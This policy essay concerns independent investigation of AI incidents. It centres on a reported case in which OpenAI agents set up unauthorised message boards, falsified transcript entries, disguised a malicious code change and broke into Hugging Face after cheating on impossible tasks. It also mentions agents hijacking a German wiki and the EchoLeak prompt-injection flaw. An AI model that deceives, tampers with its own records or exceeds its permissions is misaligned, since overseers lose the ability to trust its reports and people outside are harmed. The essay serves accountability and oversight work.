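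"Well over 95%" is slightly too confident, because finding 99 out of 100 authors is consistent with a true share just below 95%. The test is still a good one because the messages and the transcripts came from different logs, so a company would find it hard to leave agents out of one without creating a visible mismatch with the other. The test cannot detect agents that joined the attack without using the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the same internal system. The investigators thought this figure was plausible but did not check it carefully.

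The records were not fully reliable. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only falsified entries that looked like small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign of redaction.

The investigators could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the most direct test of what caused the attack. With access, the investigators could have rerun the same tasks in a sealed environment and changed one condition at a time, for example by giving the agents only solvable tasks.

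Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

Ordinary errors may have done more damage than deceit. While preparing one chart, the model overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The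 model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. They ran twelve automated searches of the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

Using another company's model would have removed the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to show its confidential transcripts to a competitor. The other company's safeguards might also have blocked the work. OpenAI had to switch off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before the outside team could use it properly, and commercial models refused to process the attack records when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI could have hosted such a model for the investigators, though it might have been less capable.

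### What the second and third visits changed

The investigators began their first visit, on 30 and 31 July, with a partial copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, but the full copy of the board arrived only late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

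OpenAI invited the investigators back to answer their questions about the data. Before returning, the investigators proposed that OpenAI provide a broader set of transcripts, but said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators started tracing messages to the agents that had written them and found that their roughly 285 transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated the share at about 30%. The investigators understood the agents' reasoning better after this visit, but they still did not know how sophisticated the coordination had been.

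On 12 August OpenAI sent the investigators the 30% figure and invited them back to examine a more complete set of transcripts. On their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, they received almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. It selected the new set with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, much as the investigators had proposed.

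The fuller set changed the findings substantially. The investigators discovered that agents had successfully falsified some transcript entries, which an earlier search had missed. They could also follow large projects from one agent to the next. They learned that a recurring label they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received a tentative report based on less than a third of the activity, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known how small that share was. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work. The tracing test probably helped too, because it gave OpenAI a number it could check instead of a general worry about missing data.

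### Criticism of the terms

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, citing *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The agreed window was 18 days, but nearly all the data came from its last week, so the newspaper's description is close to what the investigators got.

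Senator Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September on whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, why it had limited the period, and whether they had seen the full logs for the whole episode. Part of the answer is already in the outside report. OpenAI did not supply the broader data that the investigators proposed on 3 August, but on 14 August it agreed to provide most of what they requested in a revised proposal.

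Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). His point about time is fair, since the investigators themselves reported that they had not read all the results.

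OpenAI told the investigators that replacing the affected internal system on 6 July had erased the messages on an earlier board. But it wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old system's storage, so a later investigator might be able to recover some of the messages. OpenAI also kept the research model, in encrypted form.

David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on future access to the companies they investigate. He called for dozens of independent people to investigate, with as much time and access as they needed. Representative Greg Casar also wrote to OpenAI to object to the investigation's limited scope.

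New evidence soon made the investigation's scope look more important. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used as a message board from May. This was the wiki incident that OpenAI reported to the European Commission. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted.

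An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation, and said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that within a week, volunteer researchers had found signs of similar activity on more websites. The researchers believed that OpenAI's agents were behind this activity too.

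OpenAI is right that the wiki was a separate event. Its statement in July that it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale may also be true, since editing an open wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers. But the outside investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and the wiki suggests that it was. They had come across a hint of this, writing in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had described the models' general tendency, since at least May, to set up unauthorised message boards.

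### The replies

The main defence of the arrangement is that OpenAI did not have to allow it. As Nolan noted, no US law required the company to disclose such incidents, let alone to admit outsiders. OpenAI shared over a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, invited the investigators back twice, and raised tenfold the limit on how fast they could use its models. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". If they had insisted on the terms Krueger wanted, OpenAI might have refused, and the public would probably still believe that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers.

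This is a good argument for accepting the terms in July, but a company could use it to defend almost any terms. It also does not show that voluntary access is enough. Cotra told Axios that the industry needed rules enforced "uniformly and fairly", and others have called for a federal investigation board.

The investigators acknowledged the problem that Krueger described. In another footnote, they said that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

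There is some reason to believe the investigators, because they published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including a motive that differed from the company's first account and a detailed list of gaps in the data. Concern for future cooperation would be more likely to affect what they emphasised or left out, and they did not say which judgement calls it had influenced. Few investigators would volunteer such an admission, and it makes the report more credible in one way. But it also gives readers more reason to suspect some softening, because it confirms that the investigators felt pressure.

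### Which of the five claims it settled

Hugging Face had detected the attack and published an account of it two weeks before the investigators arrived at OpenAI, so nobody needed the investigation to establish that the attack had happened.

The two companies also settled most of the attribution themselves by matching their records on 20 July. OpenAI's admission is strong evidence because it was so damaging to the company. The investigators added roughly what share of the agents ran on each model, though they could not rule out a small contribution from others.

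The outside investigators contributed most to explaining the attack's cause. They used a timeline and the agents' reasoning to explain how impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared message board led to the attack, and they corrected the account of the motive. They did not establish why these models were so willing to cheat and to join an attack they recognised as outside their task. Answering that would have required evidence about training, which was out of scope, and probably experiments with the research model.

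The amount of harm was also outside the investigation's scope. The figures for servers and code repositories come from OpenAI, and Hugging Face published its own account of the damage. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI, which described it as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers.

OpenAI's own list of missed warnings is the best evidence on whether anyone could have prevented the attack. An outside fact-finder would want to know who heard about the message board in late May, why that information did not reach the people handling the outage in July, and why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The investigators could not pursue any of this because the seven agreed questions covered only the models, their instructions and the benchmark.

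## Sorting reports and dividing the work among members

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face attack and still could not read all of their results. A network that receives hundreds of reports a year cannot give each one that much attention, so it needs one rule for how closely to examine each report and another for which member examines it. Fact-checkers mostly choose their own cases, drug-safety centres divide them by country, and in aviation, the country where the accident happened leads the investigation.

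### Choosing from a shared queue

During the 2017 French presidential campaign, a rumour resurfaced that Arabic would become compulsory in French primary schools. A Tunisian news site had reported that the French and Tunisian education ministers had signed an agreement on teaching Arabic, and the French magazine *Valeurs actuelles* repeated the story. Neither mentioned that the lessons would be optional.

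Meta runs a third-party fact-checking programme, which it decided in 2025 to end in the US. Its software would look for posts spreading such a rumour, using signals such as users' flags and comments expressing disbelief, and add suspect posts to a list. Fact-checkers choose what to check, according to Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018). They need not check anything on the list and may rate stories that are not on it. Several organisations might therefore check the Arabic rumour, or none might. Any that did would publish its own article and rate the post as false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true.

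Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) explains that the company also adds notices to identical and nearly identical posts, but generally not to posts that make a similar claim in different words. This is sensible because "schools will offer Arabic" can be true when "all pupils must learn Arabic" is false. Similarly, a report that an AI agent deleted files can be true when a report that it deleted them without permission is false.

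Many fact-checkers also tag their articles with ClaimReview, a standard format for recording in a web page's code the claim, who made it, who checked it and what they concluded. Software can read these tags, so a newsroom can discover that someone else has already checked a claim. But the tag is published with the finished article, which is too late to stop two newsrooms from checking the same claim at once. An AI network could use a similar format, with a separate tag for each claim in a report, and add a public note when a member starts work.

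A shared queue leaves members free to reach their own conclusions, but whoever runs it can limit what they check. PolitiFact, one of the first partners in Meta's fact-checking programme, said in an account published by iMEdD Lab that Meta set the scope from the start and exempted politicians' speech. Members' own preferences can also leave gaps, because members who could choose any AI incident would probably pick dramatic stories about famous companies over a small firm's missing customer records.

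### Requiring a second newsroom to agree

CrossCheck, a French project that ran from 27 February to 5 May 2017, brought together more than 100 journalists from 33 newsrooms. Its members also chose what to work on, but could not publish a joint finding alone. *The Impact of CrossCheck on Journalists & the Audience* (Smyrnaios, Chauvet and Marty, 2017) reproduces the working file on the Arabic rumour. The file has standard questions about where the story first appeared, who created it and what independent evidence supports it. Journalists traced the story to the Tunisian site, noted that *Le Monde* had debunked the same claim the previous September, and marked it "caution".

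Other newsrooms could then read the file and add their logos if they agreed. Once at least two had endorsed a finding, the project's editors wrote a summary, and the news agency AFP reviewed it before publication.

CrossCheck published 67 findings and received more than 600 questions from the public. Journalists also found rumours themselves, and many questions probably overlapped, so these figures don't show what share of the questions it answered. Its newsrooms published 276 articles of their own from the project, about four for each finding, so sharing probably saved some of them from repeating the same check. Approval sometimes took several hours. One journalist complained of being told to slow down after calling a story false, which was confirmed a couple of hours later. A delay of hours can matter in the last weeks of an election, but it hardly matters in an AI investigation that takes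 weeks.

CrossCheck issued no corrections, which participants regarded as its main success. The evidence that this was due to the second endorsement is weaker. Smyrnaios and colleagues interviewed 16 participants for a study commissioned by First Draft, the nonprofit that organised the project, and had no comparison group. Even if all 67 findings were right, the underlying error rate could have been as high as about 4%. The endorsing newsrooms also read the first newsroom's file before agreeing, so they could have repeated its mistakes. In an AI incident network, the second reviewer should examine the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's conclusions.

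Some journalists had feared that others would take credit without contributing, but contributions varied over time. Local newsrooms helped when a rumour concerned their region, and AFP drew on its international staff. A harder problem was that most of the false stories were about one candidate, Emmanuel Macron. Debunking them all could make the project look partisan, but skipping some would have meant ignoring false claims to appear neutral. An AI network will face the same accusation if most of its reports concern one or two large developers. Publishing its sorting rule in advance would let critics check whether it treated those companies differently.

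### Dividing cases by country

Drug-safety reporting leaves less room for choice. A doctor in Riyadh whose patient develops liver damage after starting a new medicine can report it to Saudi Arabia's national centre. In the first three months of 2026, the centre received 27,553 reports from health professionals, 1,765 from drug companies and 465 from the public (Saudi Food and Drug Authority, 2026). The centre assesses the doctor's report and sends an anonymised version to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs in Sweden. VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. Analysts search it for patterns that would go unnoticed in any single country's reports.

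The doctor, the patient and the manufacturer may all report the same case of liver damage. If a medical journal describes the case, several companies may read the article and each file another report. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Uppsala centre looks for such duplicates.

The software compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and a broad category of symptoms. It then scores how well they match on drugs, symptoms, age, sex and dates, including dates it finds in the written description. For drugs and symptoms, the score uses the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

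score = log [P(both reports contain this detail | same case) ÷ P(both reports contain this detail | unrelated cases)]

If a fraction *p* of all reports mention a drug, two reports of the same case will both mention it with probability about *p*, ignoring recording errors. Two unrelated reports will both mention it with probability *p*². The first probability is about 1/*p* times the second, which is 1,000 times for a drug that appears in one report in 1,000 but only 10 times for a drug that appears in one in ten, so a match on a rare drug is much better evidence of duplication. The software subtracts points for mismatches, weights and adds the scores, and flags the pair if the total passes a threshold.

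A doctor checked 100 flagged pairs from each method and judged that 54% of those from the new method for medicines were true duplicates, compared with 41% for the older method. On sets of known duplicates, the new method found between 40% and 86%, while the older method found between 24% and 53%. For vaccines, 92% of the flagged pairs were true duplicates.

Much of the improvement came from using each country's own reporting rates. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the older method would have removed 5,679 as suspected duplicates, yet none of the 15 flagged pairs that the same doctor checked was a true duplicate. The older method treated drugs that were common in that country as rare because they were rare worldwide. It also performed poorly on reports from vaccination campaigns, in which many similar people receive the same product on the same day. A faulty update to a popular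 AI agent could similarly produce hundreds of nearly identical reports from different customers. A network should link these as related incidents but count them separately.

Software can suggest which reports are duplicates, but someone with the full reports should confirm them. Barrett and colleagues found that even a human reader could not recognise some true duplicates from the anonymised versions alone in VigiBase. In an AI network, the member that receives a report should therefore look for duplicates before removing names.

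Duplicate reports are also worth keeping once someone has linked them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports in the US database and added information to another 7% from other sources. In the deleted-records case, a second report from the vendor might contain the one log entry the firm cannot see.

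### Why a pile of reports proves little

Even after analysts remove duplicates, the number of reports does not show how often a product causes harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone. In 2021 Neil Miller, a longtime vaccine critic, published a journal article on 2,605 infant deaths reported to VAERS. He found that 75% had occurred within seven days of vaccination and called such patterns "highly suggestive of a causal relationship". The publisher removed the article in April 2026, citing serious flaws in its method, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts study tying sudden infant death syndrome to vaccinations* (2026).

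The same figure could arise even if vaccines caused no deaths. Suppose 100 infants die from unrelated causes in each of the four weeks after a vaccination. Parents and doctors are more likely to suspect the vaccine when a death follows soon afterwards, so they report 30 deaths from the first week and 5, 3 and 2 from the next three. Of the 40 reports, 30 (75%) concern the first week. The database omits the other 360 deaths, so nobody could discover from the reports alone that blaming the vaccine was a mistake.

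In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine division, told staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 of 96 children whose deaths were reported to VAERS. The FDA's safety reviewers had examined the available medical records, autopsy reports and death certificates for all 96. CIDRAP's opinion article *Manufacturing a scandal* says they classed no death as certainly caused by vaccination, two as probably caused by it, five as possibly caused by it and 62 as unlikely to have been caused by it. They could not assess the other 27. The reviewers still recommended a boxed warning on the vaccines' labels.

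AI incident reports have the same bias. A firm that loses its records a week after installing an AI agent will suspect the agent, while a firm without one will blame a person or a disk and report nothing to an AI database. A hundred reports of agents deleting data would be a good reason to investigate, but would not show that agents delete more data than employees do. Specialists could not assess over a quarter of the children's deaths, even after gathering what records they could. A network that reviews AI incidents should expect to be unable to assess many of its cases, and should consider what evidence exists before assigning staff.

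The volume of reports also limits what a national centre can do. The FDA has processed about 6 million reports a year on products from drugs to pet food, using seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to operate. That is roughly $6 a report, which is enough to store it and make it searchable but not to have a doctor investigate it.

### Giving the lead to the place of the accident

Aviation investigates far fewer cases, in much more depth, and settles in advance who will lead. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty that also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country where an accident happens, called the state of occurrence, must investigate it or delegate the investigation. It appoints an investigator-in-charge and notifies four other states:

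- the state of registry, where the aircraft is registered
- the state of the operator, where the airline has its main place of business
- the state of design
- the state of manufacture.

Each of these states can appoint an accredited representative with a team of advisers, and can comment on the draft report. The representative may visit the scene and examine the wreckage, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Annex 13 has a separate provision for states whose citizens were among the dead or seriously injured.

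ICAO allows the state of occurrence to delegate all or part of an investigation to another state or a regional organisation, for example because it lacks the staff or cannot reach the site. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost more citizens than any other country. Malaysia was the state of registry and of the operator, and the United States was the state of design and manufacture. The Netherlands had none of the standard roles, but it had a capable investigation board and a strong reason to find the cause.

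If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, any of the other four can ask in writing to take over. If no reply comes within 30 days, the state that asked should proceed, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. One government therefore cannot block an investigation by failing to reply.

### A sorting rule for AI incidents

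An AI network could run a shared queue for routine work, require a second opinion in disputes, and appoint a lead for the few cases that need a full investigation. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, similarly proposes wide reporting of AI incidents, with an independent board to investigate only the significant ones.

After merging duplicates, a network could sort incidents by asking:

- How severe was the alleged harm or, for a near miss, the harm that could plausibly have followed?
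- Is this a new kind of failure, or one that investigators already understand?
- Does anyone with direct knowledge dispute a claim that matters?
- Do records exist that could settle the open questions?

The fourth question should come first, because investigators can do little without evidence. Adding up points for all four would be a mistake, since a severe, new and disputed incident could then get a full investigation even with no evidence to examine. If evidence exists, the other three answers determine the level of investigation.

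| Level | Which incidents qualify | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigation | Severe harm or a severe near miss, if the failure is new or a key claim is disputed | A lead and several members seek records, interviews and tests |
| Two-member review | Moderate harm with a disputed key claim | Two members examine the records separately, then compare findings |
| Desk review | Any other incident that is severe, new or disputed | One member checks public evidence and whatever the parties send |
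| Logging | Everything else, and any incident with no evidence beyond the report | Record the claims as unverified and link related reports |

The Hugging Face attack was severe and new, so it would get a full investigation even though OpenAI admitted responsibility. The deletion of a Swedish television season caused moderate harm, and the parties dispute whether AI was involved, so it would get a two-member review, as would the deleted-records case. Anthropic's false murder tip did little harm but was unusual enough for a desk review. A politician's made-up quotation has already been admitted, so it would need only a log entry.

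"Records exist" must mean that someone holds them, even if the holder won't share them. Otherwise a company could move its own case down to the log by refusing to cooperate. If a company refuses, the network should keep the case at its level, publish what it can establish, and state which records the company withheld.

Severity and novelty are only guesses at this stage. A claimant can exaggerate the harm to get attention, and a developer can describe something new as a routine bug. Members should re-sort a case when important evidence arrives, and give a random sample of logged incidents a desk review to see how many they misjudged. Press coverage should not be a criterion, because an AI failure can be dangerous before any journalist notices it. CrossCheck did have good reason to consider how far a rumour had spread, since publicising an obscure one could have brought it to more people.

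Members could choose desk reviews from the queue and mark the ones they have taken, and a coordinator could assign any left after a fixed time. Members should have less choice over two-member reviews. The coordinator could pick one reviewer for relevant expertise and take the other from a rota, so that two organisations with the same outlook do not always work together.

### How much work this would be

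To illustrate how the workload divides, suppose a network receives 1,000 reports a year and 200 are duplicates, leaving 800 incidents. Assume also that reading, sorting and logging takes one hour per report, and that a full investigation takes 1,500 hours. That is about ten times what three people can work in six eight-hour days, the length of the outside team's visits to OpenAI.

| Work | Number a year | Staff hours each | Total hours | Share of hours |
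|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and logging | 1,000 reports | 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Desk review | 180 incidents | 8 | 1,440 | 7% |
| Two-member review | 50 incidents | 80 (40 per member) | 4,000 | 19% |
| Full investigation | 10 incidents | 1,500 | 15,000 | 70% |
| Total | | | 21,440 | 100% (rounded) |

The other 560 incidents stay in the log. At 1,600 working hours a year, the network needs between 13 and 14 full-time staff, not counting managers, lawyers or technical support. To check whether the sorting works, the network could give one in twenty of the logged incidents a desk review. This would add 28 reviews and 224 hours, an increase of only 1%.

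On these assumptions, the number of full investigations largely determines the budget. Another 1,000 reports that needed only logging would add 5% to the workload. Moving ten cases from two-member review to full investigation would add 14,200 hours, or 66%, and require about nine more staff. A network can therefore accept reports from anyone, but it needs a strict test for opening a full investigation and probably an annual limit. The limit would sometimes delay a deserving case, and the network should say so publicly when that happens.

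### Who leads when the parties are in different countries

Investigators can usually tell which country an aircraft crashed in, but an AI incident may have no obvious location. In the deleted-records case, the firm might be in Portugal, its database on a server in Ireland, and the vendor that runs the agent in Canada. The agent could use a model developed in the United States.

The member in the country of the harmed person or organisation, here Portugal, should normally lead. The network will know that country from the first report, but finding out where a model was running may take weeks. A Portuguese member can also interview the firm's staff in their own language and is less likely to depend on the American developer for future access. The server's location matters much less, because the firm may have picked Ireland from a list of server locations.

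Members in Canada and the United States should have seats, as the states of the operator, design and manufacture do in aviation. If a company has offices in many countries, the network could use its principal place of business to decide which country counts as the operator's. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* describes the same test for airlines. Most AI systems have no equivalent of an aircraft's state of registry. American members would have seats in many cases, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does when an aircraft is American-designed or American-built, under the federal rule reproduced by FindLaw.

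A Portuguese member leading a case may not know how to analyse an agent's session records, but it could delegate that part of the work. A Canadian member, for example, could examine the vendor's records while the Portuguese member assessed the loss, interviewed the firm and wrote the findings. The lead could also delegate the whole case, but preferably not to a member that relies on the developer's goodwill. If an incident harmed people in many countries, the coordinator could choose a lead from the members in those countries, starting where the harm was worst.

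This rule would have put a German member in charge of the case of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. It would have given a seat to one American member, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. An AI network would need a much shorter deadline than aviation's 30 days, perhaps three working days, because a vendor may routinely delete session records while members are still deciding who will lead.

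Naming a member as lead gives it no legal power. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010) explains that the treaty obliges the state of occurrence to hold an inquiry in certain circumstances. A government can also pass laws that let its investigators secure the wreckage. But a Portuguese nonprofit leading the deleted-records case would have to persuade the Canadian vendor to hand over its session record, or find an authority that could demand it.

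## Obtaining and protecting the evidence

In the deleted-records case, the vendor may have erased its session record before anyone asks for it. If the vendor does send a file, the firm will want some assurance that nobody has edited it.

### Which records settle which questions

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace an agent's failure to three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the context it worked in, and errors in how the agent understood its task, made decisions or acted. They list the records that could test for each kind. A user's prompt can reveal only a problem of context, such as a vague request, while the agent's written reasoning can point to any of the three.

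METR proposed wider access in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. METR wants outside investigators to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table combines the two lists.

| Evidence | Usual holder | Question it helps to settle |
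|---|---|---|
| User's prompts and the vendor's standing instructions | Vendor | Did someone ask for the action, and how clearly? |
| Activity log with times and account names | Vendor | Which system acted, and in what order did things happen? |
| The agent's written reasoning | Vendor or model developer | Did the agent misread the request, or understand it and do something else? |
| Tool and permission records | Customer and vendor | What could the agent reach, and who could have restricted it? |
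| State of the database before and after | Customer | Did the event happen, and how much did the customer lose? |
| Model version, settings and change log | Vendor and developer | Did a recent update introduce the fault? |
| Staff interviews | Both sides | Who knew of the risk, and what did they decide? |
| Ability to rerun the model | Developer | Does the same request lead to the same action? |
| Searches of training data | Developer | Did similar behaviour occur during training? |

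The EchoLeak security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much an investigator can learn without these records. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public notices that Microsoft's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's reasoning record might have shown which happened, though they warn that written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reaches its answer.

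An agent's later explanations are weaker evidence than its reasoning at the time. If the firm asked the agent why it had deleted the records, it might apologise for acting without permission, because models often apologise when a user complains. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* advises treating such statements as artifacts, not testimony. It also recommends checking whether the agent could write to its own record, and whether software had shortened the earlier conversation to save space. Shortening could have removed the sentence in which the employee said which customers to delete.

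The firm also holds evidence that could embarrass it. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how an agent got access to each tool, for instance through the user's password or an account of its own. The firm may have given the agent an administrator's password because that was quicker than setting up a restricted account. An investigator who asked only the vendor for records would not find this out.

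METR's list suits severe or new incidents. The most thorough step on it is retraining a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The outside team at OpenAI had transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model. The deleted-records case needs only one session record, the database logs, the access settings and perhaps a rerun. A network should ask for the least evidence that could settle the dispute, since a vendor is more likely to hand over one customer's session than its training data.

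### Preserving records before companies delete them

Many of these records are deleted on a schedule. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. A customer who took that long to notice a problem could find that a record kept for 30 days had been deleted six weeks earlier.

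Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when someone needs to investigate. They also recommend a longer default period for agents that do riskier work, such as making financial decisions or buying things from a user's account. This is a reasonable balance, because complete logs contain private conversations, and storing all of them for years would put users' privacy at risk.

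Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the model provider, with some exceptions, does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. A hospital may have good privacy reasons for wanting one, but after an incident, the only record will be whatever the hospital or its software supplier kept. A customer with such an agreement should keep its own log, at least for agents that can delete or send things.

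Current law does little to ensure that this evidence is preserved. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois do not specify what evidence developers must keep. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam for rules on halting AI systems, and finds that none fully specifies what a company must preserve when it halts a system.

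US prosecutors may now put some pressure on companies to keep records. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did. They should also ask whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). Blanche's memo creates no new duty to keep records, but it gives companies a reason to keep them, because prosecutors weigh the quality of a company's controls when they decide how to treat it. This will matter most to companies that think they could face a federal criminal investigation, and probably few vendors of database agents do.

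A network should therefore send both sides a preservation request on the day it opens a case. The network would list the records to keep and the dates they cover, and ask each side to suspend automatic deletion. Keeping the records would not commit either side to sharing them, so a refusal would be hard to justify, and the network could publish it.

### How other investigators get evidence

Accident boards can compel people to cooperate. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter the place where wreckage lies, inspect related records and facilities, and subpoena witnesses and documents. Until the NTSB takes custody, the airline must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders, and may move wreckage only for reasons such as rescuing people or preventing further damage. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code imposes civil penalties for breaking several rules on aircraft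 accident investigations. Knowingly hiding part of a crashed aircraft is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Once the NTSB has a recorder, its staff document who holds it, when it changes hands and what each person does to it. This chain of custody lets others check that nobody had an unrecorded opportunity to tamper with the recorder. Digital evidence needs a similar record of who exported each file, from which system, at what time and with what search. The search matters because an accurate file can still mislead if someone chose its contents badly, as happened with the transcripts OpenAI first gave its outside investigators.

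These powers do not help if the evidence no longer exists. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year Congress required recorders that keep 25 hours. An AI vendor that deletes records after 30 days can destroy evidence in the same way when a customer is slow to notice a loss.

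Fact-checkers cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, so they rely on what is public or volunteered and on requests for comment. If the vendor replied that "an employee authorised the deletion", it would at least be committed to an account that later evidence could contradict.

Drug-safety centres depend largely on follow-up questions. If a doctor reports liver damage after a new medicine, the centre may ask when the patient started taking it, what else they took, and whether the liver recovered once they stopped. Doctors have little reason to mislead the centre, but they may be too busy to answer, and they cannot supply the result of a blood test that nobody ordered. An AI incident network could also use standard follow-up questions, such as whether the agent had its own account and whether a backup exists. But the people answering would often have money at stake, so the network would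 need to check more of their answers.

Governments have begun to compel evidence in AI cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and then served the company with an investigative subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The subpoena can force OpenAI to hand over records it would not volunteer. But Bonta's office is investigating to enforce the law, so it may keep what it learns confidential and has no duty to explain the incident to the public.

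Federal officials have concentrated on getting companies to report. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies also published voluntary incident-response practices. Reporting does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will examine the evidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

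Perez calls for regulators and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to evidence. Until they have it, a private network's best substitute is probably a contract. A customer could refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor agreed to preserve session records after a complaint and release them to the network at the customer's request. Large customers could insist on this more easily than small ones, but a vendor that had accepted the clause once would have less reason to refuse it to others. The clause would not help outsiders whom the agent harmed, since they have no contract with the vendor.

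### Checking for altered records

An investigator who receives records from one side of a dispute has to consider whether anyone changed them. The simplest protection is for someone else to hold a copy from the start. The vendor's software could write each session record both to the vendor's storage and to storage the firm controls. Neither party could then alter its copy without creating a mismatch with the other.

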